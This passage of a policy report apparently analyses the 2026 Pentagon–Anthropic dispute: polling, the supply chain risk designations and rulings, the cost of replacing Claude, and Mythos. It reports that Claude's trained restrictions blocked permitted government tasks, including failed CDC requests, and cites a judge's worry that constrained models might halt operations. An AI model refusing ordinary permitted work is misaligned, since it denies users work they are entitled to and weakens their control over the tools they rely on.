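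| Change Research | Who should decide if a company objects to a military use? | 42% company, 23% compromise, 17% military |
| Change Research | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth |
| Demand Progress | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| Demand Progress | Should it be able to do so to analyse citizens' personal data? | 66% no |

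The companies' position had more support in every case, and people objected more to surveillance at home than to military operations. In the Demand Progress poll, even 52 per cent of Republicans opposed compelled access to analyse citizens' data. Demand Progress is an advocacy group with an interest in the result, but ITIF's survey also found that more people opposed (45 per cent) than supported (35 per cent) using emergency laws to force companies to comply.

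Party loyalty strongly affected the answers once the question named a politician. In ITIF's survey, 43 per cent of Republicans said companies should be allowed to restrict military use. When Change Research asked voters to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, only 14 per cent of Republicans chose Anthropic and 62 per cent chose Hegseth, while Democrats preferred Anthropic by 78 per cent to 4. These figures contradict Change Research's claim that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines".

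In ITIF's survey, 56 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12 per cent had heard a lot. Many were therefore reacting to a pollster's summary for the first time, and their answers could easily change.

People can support the limits that AI companies set on military use without trusting the companies. In ITIF's poll, 22 per cent of people said they most trusted an independent scientific or ethics board with decisions about AI. AI companies and the military got 14 per cent each, and a quarter of people were unsure. Many Americans seem to want somebody to restrain the military's use of AI, and in this dispute a company was the only option.

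### Did customers leave ChatGPT?

Some customers also acted on their views. OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on Friday 27 February 2026. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites data from the market research firm Sensor Tower showing that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the app's one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent that Saturday. Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, linked its rise to the OpenAI deal.

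The loss was probably smaller than these percentages suggest. They compare one day with the day before and don't show how many people were involved. OpenAI had just reported 900 million weekly users worldwide, according to 9to5Mac, so a 1 per cent loss would have required nine million people to leave. Some people who deleted the app may have kept their accounts or come back.

Claude was also gaining users before the dispute reached its peak. It had entered the American top ten on 13 February, after an advertising campaign around the Super Bowl that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports a caution from the data firm Similarweb that politics may not fully explain the surge. But uninstalls jumped the day after the Pentagon deal was announced, so the deal is the most likely cause of that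 jump.

People who switched to Claude were rewarding Anthropic for the limits it had set. They were not avoiding military suppliers, since the Pentagon already used Anthropic's model on its classified networks. A company that sells to both consumers and the military may therefore face a bigger commercial risk from weak limits than from a defence contract itself.

### What attitudes can predict about recruitment

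RAND asked engineers whether they were comfortable with a use of AI, while CSET asked whether they would work on it. Neither question shows what people do when their job is at stake. Aiken and colleagues came closer by asking what people would do if their employer bid for the contract in the experiment. Across all five contracts, 36 per cent said they would express interest in joining the project, 24 per cent would do nothing and 20 per cent would avoid working on it. Resigning, protesting publicly and speaking out publicly were the least popular choices. Similarly, at Google in 2026, far more people signed letters than resigned.

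Engineers could quietly avoid military projects more easily in 2020 than they can now. An engineer who didn't want to work on battlefield headsets could ask to work on something else. But if a company sells its general-purpose model to the Pentagon, the engineers who train that model can't keep their work out of military use. Some people who would once have changed teams may now have to accept this or leave.

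Surveys of current staff also miss people who never applied. Some of CSET's respondents said concerns about the Pentagon had affected their past decisions about where to work. If many specialists avoid military suppliers, the staff of those companies will seem more content with military work than the profession as a whole, and the companies will still have fewer people to hire from.

A small minority of objectors can matter if they are hard to replace. Suppose a project depends on ten such specialists, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to work on it. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and a company may find a substitute or persuade the objector to stay. But a company could still have serious trouble staffing a project that 95 per cent of surveyed specialists accept. Records of declined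 job offers and refused assignments, broken down by role, would be a better guide than surveys, but companies rarely publish them.

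## Can a government make a company drop its limits on military use?

The American government has pressured Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, but the company has kept them. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then used two different laws to designate the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product endangers government systems. One court has struck down the designation under the first law, and another has upheld the designation under the second. Meanwhile the Pentagon got the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitors.

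### From negotiation to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public chronology of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for them. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". While these two limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million.

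The limits became a problem in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. This presumably made it harder for Michael to compromise, because a concession to Anthropic would now break a general rule.

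In February Axios reported that the military had used Claude in its intervention in Venezuela. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had remarked to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's use in an operation, questioning that use. Lin does not name the operation, but it was probably the one in Venezuela. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Pentagon officials still cited the remark as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

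Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

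President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here", but the two sides never reached an agreement.

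### Is a usage limit a veto?

The Pentagon's main argument is that military decisions should rest with people who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Joel Thayer makes this case for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

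As an example of how such a veto might work, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but for a commander, having to call a company during an operation could be worse than an outright ban, which at least allows time to arrange another tool.

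The Pentagon also worried that Claude's training might make it refuse a task even if the contract allowed it. A refusal during a battle would be more serious than the best-documented case, which was civilian. In 2025 some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention failed because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

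Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model can combine purchased personal data far faster than human analysts could. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails, so the Pentagon had reason to take these warnings seriously even if it thought it should make the final decision.

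Amodei also denied that Anthropic wanted to run military operations. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was claiming a veto, since a customer who can leave does not have to accept the supplier's limits. It is less convincing if leaving takes months, as it did here because the military had built Claude into other systems.

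Both sides may have exaggerated what the limits could do. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Because the company could not see how the military used Claude, it would have had to rely on military lawyers to respect the contract, or on someone to leak a violation. The limits therefore hindered operations less than the word "veto" implies, and protected the public less than many of Anthropic's supporters probably assumed.

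### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth made one designation under a defence procurement law, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared attacks through the global supply chain for information technology. The law covers the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, or deliberately build something harmful into it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered.

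He made the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives agencies across the government a similar power. The act's definition of the risk refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary", and includes manipulation as well as sabotage. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that companies must challenge a decision under this law within 60 days, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California. Lin, who heard the California case, also ruled on the announcements of 27 February.

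| Measure | What it did | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Lin found it unlawful |
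| Designation under the 2018 Act, 3 March | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

The Pentagon is currently allowed to bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude in unrelated business. Civilian agencies can still buy from Anthropic.

### Why Anthropic won in California

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked all the measures before her. In her final ruling on 27 August, she held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. Otherwise, she reasoned, the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too difficult to trust.

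The Pentagon's technical case also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic submitted uncontested evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

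The government's procedure was also flawed. Hegseth told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin found that the government violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting on the accusations without first giving the company a chance to answer them.

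Lin's most contested finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that the limits had existed for two years, and that nobody in the government had called the company a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government replied that it would not have kept negotiating if the dispute had been about speech. Lin took the continued talks as evidence against the government, because officials who really feared sabotage would have been unlikely to pursue a new contract.

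Speech is harder to separate from bargaining than this suggests. Amodei's public statement was also his refusal of the Pentagon's terms, so the government was reacting to both at once. Under the law, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them without that speech. That would have been hard for measures as broad as a boycott by every military contractor, which the government admitted it had no statutory authority to order.

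### Why the Pentagon won in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

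Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion of 25 September, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk under the 2018 Act. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and cited the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

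The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. In their view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured regulating AI. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. They concluded that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

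Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. According to Clearinghouse, her dissent was about whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. She presumably thought it did not, since she voted against the designation.

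The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently. Anthropic fits much more easily under a law about "any person" than under one about an "adversary". The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin was considering a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, both announced with insults, while the D.C. Circuit was considering only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain. But the courts also interpreted the same events differently, above all whether the government was punishing criticism or enforcing a term it wanted.

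The majority's argument about refusals is stronger than Michael's original warning about sabotage, because a model can fail in an operation without anyone intending harm. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If refusals are enough to make Claude a supply chain risk, it is hard to see which AI supplier would avoid the label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

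On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

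### Cancelling, switching and compelling

The government could have stopped buying from Anthropic without either designation. Lin said repeatedly that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The law blog Notice & Comment notes that the Pentagon invoked the rarely used 2018 Act instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. The Pentagon's best defence is that Claude also reached it through contractors such as Palantir, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed the model. But it could have told those contractors which models it would accept. Lin added that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned this concern when justifying the designation.

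Switching to a rival did more to get the Pentagon the terms it wanted. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its agreement on the day of the deadline, and Google signed two months later. One company's limit therefore constrains the state most when that company is clearly ahead of its rivals or its model is hard to remove.

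The Defense Production Act is different because it could force a company to supply a product it does not want to sell. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. It allows the president to make companies accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime.

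Nobody has tested how far this power extends to the terms on which a company supplies an AI model. The government would have a strong case if it ordered Claude on Anthropic's existing terms and demanded priority for computing capacity. Its case would be weaker if it ordered the same model without the two limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that the limits were such terms. The government might answer that the company had already negotiated special terms for military customers, or that the power to allocate services goes further than these rules.

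An order to train a new version of Claude that refused fewer requests would be the most doubtful. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. A court might also have to decide whether telling a company how its model should respond violates the company's freedom of speech. Even if the government won, it would depend on the company's researchers to do the work well, and some of them might resign.

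The Pentagon already had Claude on its networks in February, so a successful order under the Act could have removed the legal limits without any new engineering. Yet Hegseth chose the designation instead. Lin saw a contradiction between Hegseth's two threats, since invoking the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a danger. A product can be both essential and risky, but the threat to compel Anthropic fits badly with a fear of sabotage, because a company forced to supply the military would have more reason to resent the military.

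### The effect on other suppliers

The technology industry mostly took Anthropic's side in court. Outsiders filed 15 briefs supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They included former military leaders, trade associations and employees of Anthropic's rivals. AFPI's Thayer wrote the only outside brief supporting the government.

Trade associations told Lin that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". Anthropic said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about the consequences of working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it between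 half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. These claims come from interested parties, but the government did not rebut the estimates.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling has renewed the uncertainty. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Contractors that do stop would be applying much of the boycott that Lin struck down.

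So far, however, the dispute has not visibly made other companies less willing to sell to the Pentagon. Eight of them agreed in May to put their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fear may have influenced the terms they accepted, but it is hard to say how much, because Google already wanted more military work and OpenAI announced its deal before Hegseth had signed the formal designation. The agreements also don't show which companies stayed away, or which decided not to ask for a limit they would otherwise have wanted.

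The government's treatment of Anthropic may leave the Pentagon with worse information. The Pentagon needs its suppliers to say when a model is not reliable enough for a task, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly such a warning. A group of 38 employees of AI companies told Lin that the government's actions could chill professional debate about the technology's risks. A supplier that saw how Anthropic was treated might still report a fault in private, but it has more reason to stop pressing the point once an official disagrees.

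The government's later dealings with Anthropic have weakened the deterrent somewhat. In April, while Lin's temporary order was in force, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and still do business with the government because other agencies badly wanted its model. A start-up that depended on one defence contract could not count on the same treatment.

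## What did the Pentagon lose by removing Anthropic's models?

Removing Claude forced the Pentagon to spend months rebuilding, and many users temporarily lost the model they liked best. Public evidence does not show a lasting loss of military capability. A senior official said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 2026, but the department has published no before-and-after measure of performance, cost or delay.

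The removal is still the best available test of what happens when a state loses a frontier supplier, because in 2026 the Pentagon removed a model that its forces were using in a war. When Google left Project Maven, the programme's early models were often wrong and other companies were already working on it. However, the Pentagon chose to end its relationship with Anthropic and kept using Claude while it prepared alternatives, so a supplier that withdrew overnight could do much more damage.

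### Where the military used Claude

Until early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the military used it mainly to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them faster than an analyst could. This helped sustain a very fast campaign against Iran. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, but he was describing AI in general, so his figure does not show how much Claude contributed.

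Much of the Pentagon's dependence on Claude came from what people had built with it. Palantir's Maven Smart System contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform as well as replace the model. Developers inside the Pentagon had also made agents to search large amounts of data, and they expected to lose them. Prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, so developers have to rewrite and retest them even if the new model is just as capable.

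Senior officials seem to have realised this late. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Emil Michael took the problem to Hegseth after the January raid in Venezuela. Michael said the department's leaders then saw that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded", while its competitors had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work with customers.

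### A deadline that moved twice

On 27 February President Trump gave the Pentagon six months, until 27 August, to phase out Claude. On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, set a 180-day deadline, which moved the date to 2 September. On 2 April she signed a second memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memos almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A week earlier, a federal judge in California had temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's designations of the company, which probably explains the change.

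The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and officials were to remove Anthropic's products from such critical systems first. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. Contractors had to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's products on defence work. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes a prediction of "a flurry of waiver requests", partly because contractors might struggle to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic. The number of exemptions Davies granted and the systems they covered would be a good indication of where Claude was hardest to replace.

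The Pentagon was slow to replace Anthropic's models at first. In mid-March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, when 49 of the 180 days had passed. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

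On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense pointed out that even finding them could be difficult. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought relies on Claude.

Some of the delay was deliberate. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, describes staff who were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. Others were preparing to switch back because they expected the two sides to settle. That was a reasonable guess, since Michael had recently told Anthropic that they were very close to a deal. The time the removal took is therefore a poor measure of its technical difficulty.

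On 25 September, four days before the final deadline, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain, so the staff who had waited for a reversal did not get one. A ruling against the department could have obliged it to undo some of the removal work.

### Did the replacements work as well?

The clearest reports of harm come from the first weeks. One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to doing some tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code. An IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

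The Pentagon seems to have been much faster than that. On 10 September, just over six months after the first memo, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". He said officers who used Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

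Michael has a strong interest in this account being believed, since he led the negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the justification for one of the designations. It is also unclear whether he meant 90 per cent of systems, of users or of the total volume of work, which could be very different amounts. The systems that move last are often the hardest to convert, and an estimate made in early September does not show that the remaining work moved on time.

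The people who complained in March also had a stake in the decision. Some had spent months building tools they were about to lose, and contractors faced the cost of replacing Claude in their own products. The two groups may also have been judging different models. Michael's officers were comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a version of Claude that the Pentagon was phasing out and had little reason to update. ChatGPT could have been better than the Claude they knew, while a current Claude might have been better than both.

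The number of Maven users doubled between January and September 2026, which suggests that removing Anthropic's models did not cripple the system. But each user could still be getting slightly worse results. A proper test would give the old and new versions of Maven the same intelligence reports, then compare how long each took and how many errors analysts found. The cost of the change would include what contractors charged to rebuild and recertify systems, and the delay would be the number of days each unit worked without a model. Outsiders would struggle to measure these losses even if they had the dates and bills, because little is public about what the models are used for.

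### From one model to several

The Pentagon began looking for other suppliers before it broke with Anthropic. Michael approached OpenAI, brought in xAI and tried to get Google's models approved for classified use. "I want all of them", he said in March, and he wanted them on identical terms, because he needed redundancy.

On 1 May the department announced the agreements for its secret and higher-level networks. It named seven companies in the morning and added Oracle a few hours later, Breaking Defense reported. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) presented ChatGPT and other systems as replacements for Claude. *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (Washington Technology, 2026) mentions a planned focus on "streamlining data synthesis", which is close to the work Claude had been doing. But of the eight companies, only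 OpenAI, Google and SpaceX could realistically supply a replacement.

Vincent reports that the dispute with Anthropic derailed the Pentagon's plan to add Claude to the GenAI.mil portal on unclassified networks. Gemini was the portal's only frontier model for almost nine months, until ChatGPT and Grok arrived, though the dispute does not explain why those two took so long.

Michael now says that relying on one model was a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because soldiers would have been left with an inferior tool if that model had fallen behind its competitors. He is right that several suppliers protect the Pentagon better than one, and the dispute pushed it to find them. But the Pentagon could have added OpenAI, Google and xAI without removing Anthropic, and the removal left it with one fewer frontier supplier.

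Having several contracts provides redundancy only if users can switch between models easily. A unit that writes all its workflows for ChatGPT will have to do the same rebuilding if it loses ChatGPT. The Pentagon has also spread its work over more models but concentrated much of it on one platform, Palantir's Maven. If Palantir became unavailable, having three models would be of limited help.

Smaller companies hope to benefit as well. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, describes a surge of enquiries from the military and investors to start-ups such as EdgeRunner AI and the 19-employee Smack Technologies. The people reporting this surge were selling to the Pentagon, so they had an interest in reporting strong demand, and the enquiries may not lead to contracts. A company as small as Smack can't train a frontier model, but it might adapt an open-weight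 model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, for a narrow military task.

### Mythos and the agencies that kept access

A customer that drops a supplier also gives up whatever the supplier releases next. In April 2026, about a month after the designation, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company restricted it to about 40 organisations because of those abilities. A military needs such a model to find flaws in its own software before an enemy does and to attack enemy software.

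Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. As a rough estimate, if other companies had kept to the trend, an agency without Mythos would have waited about seven months for a model that could exploit flaws equally well.

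The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, apparently did not have to wait. Two sources told Axios that the agency was using Mythos Preview (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026), and Kanchwala adds that it was reportedly looking for vulnerabilities. Axios wrote that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

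If the reports are correct, the ban affected the Pentagon unevenly. Analysts who used Claude to read intelligence reports had to change models, while one of the Pentagon's most technically demanding agencies got Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model. That would have reduced the loss where Anthropic's lead probably mattered most. The agency could warn other parts of the military about flaws it found with Mythos, but they could not use the model on their own software or for their own operations.

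Civilian agencies could also return to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing how to deploy Mythos within the federal government, and the California ruling in August left these agencies free to buy from the company.

Officials continued to disagree about Anthropic. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. The American government as a whole therefore lost less than the Pentagon did.

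### Obstacles inside the government

For much everyday work, the choice of model may matter less than what the Pentagon lets people do with it. One official, who pays for Claude privately, told Vincent in September that work that takes 20 minutes at home would take four hours on government systems.

Claude itself, which GenAI.mil has never offered, could explain part of the difference. But the official blamed features the portal lacked. GenAI.mil had no programming interface, which would let other software send requests to a model directly, and the official could not build agents there or use the model inside an email inbox. Adding Claude to the portal would have fixed none of this. Even if a better model had cut the four hours by a quarter, the work would still have taken three hours, nine times as long as at home.

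This is one person's estimate, probably for tasks that suit AI well, so it should not be applied to the whole department. The restrictions may also have varied between users. A photograph published with Vincent's article shows members of the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July. The official may not have had access to the agent-building feature, or may have wanted more capable agents.

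Users' habits are another obstacle. A second official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, because using AI is a skill they have to learn. Changing models can set this learning back. The IT contractor who praised Claude said technical staff hated the ban because "they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Users can apply some of what they have learned to another model, but they have to find out where the new one makes mistakes.

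Slow approvals, unsuitable data and difficult procurement held back military AI long before the dispute with Anthropic. Slow approvals also made losing the company more disruptive. If the Pentagon could approve a new model within weeks and connect it through standard interfaces, it could replace a supplier much more easily. Hegseth aimed for this in his January strategy, but Claude was already embedded by then.

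The Pentagon probably lost more on classified networks. It had not yet connected GenAI.mil to the data and software that office workers needed, so they lost little when it removed Claude. Intelligence analysts using Maven already had a model with those connections. Removing Claude there undid work that the department had paid for, and Palantir had to redo parts of it.

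## What have antitrust cases required of the companies that build frontier AI?

Antitrust orders limit how Google may distribute its Gemini chatbot in the United States and require it to offer search data to competitors, including AI companies. But no American antitrust order has dictated how a company trains a frontier model, where it gets computing power, which AI firms it invests in or what it sells to the government. The Justice Department asked a court to make Google give up its stakes in other AI companies, including Anthropic, but withdrew the request in March 2025.

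### What American antitrust law forbids

A company may legally have a monopoly in the United States, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids it to gain or keep one by shutting out competitors instead of offering a better product. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these laws, and states can also sue.

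A case starts with an investigation, in which the agency can compel companies to hand over documents. If the agency sues, a judge decides whether the company broke the law and may then hold another trial to choose the remedy. A behavioural remedy sets rules for the company's conduct, while a structural remedy makes it sell part of its business. Either side can appeal.

An antitrust remedy should free the market from the illegal conduct, take away what the company gained by it and prevent a repeat. A judge cannot use it to address unrelated problems. This limit kept several proposals about AI out of the judgment against Google.

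| Case or inquiry | Latest known position | What orders have changed for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google search | Final judgment in December 2025; both sides appealed | Distribution of Gemini; AI rivals' right to search data |
| Google advertising | Court refused a break-up in September 2026; Google appealed | Nothing directly |
| Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | FTC lost in November 2025 and appealed | Nothing |
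| FTC inquiry into Microsoft | No known lawsuit | Nothing |
| FTC study of cloud and AI partnerships | Staff report in January 2025 | Nothing |

### Google's stake in Anthropic

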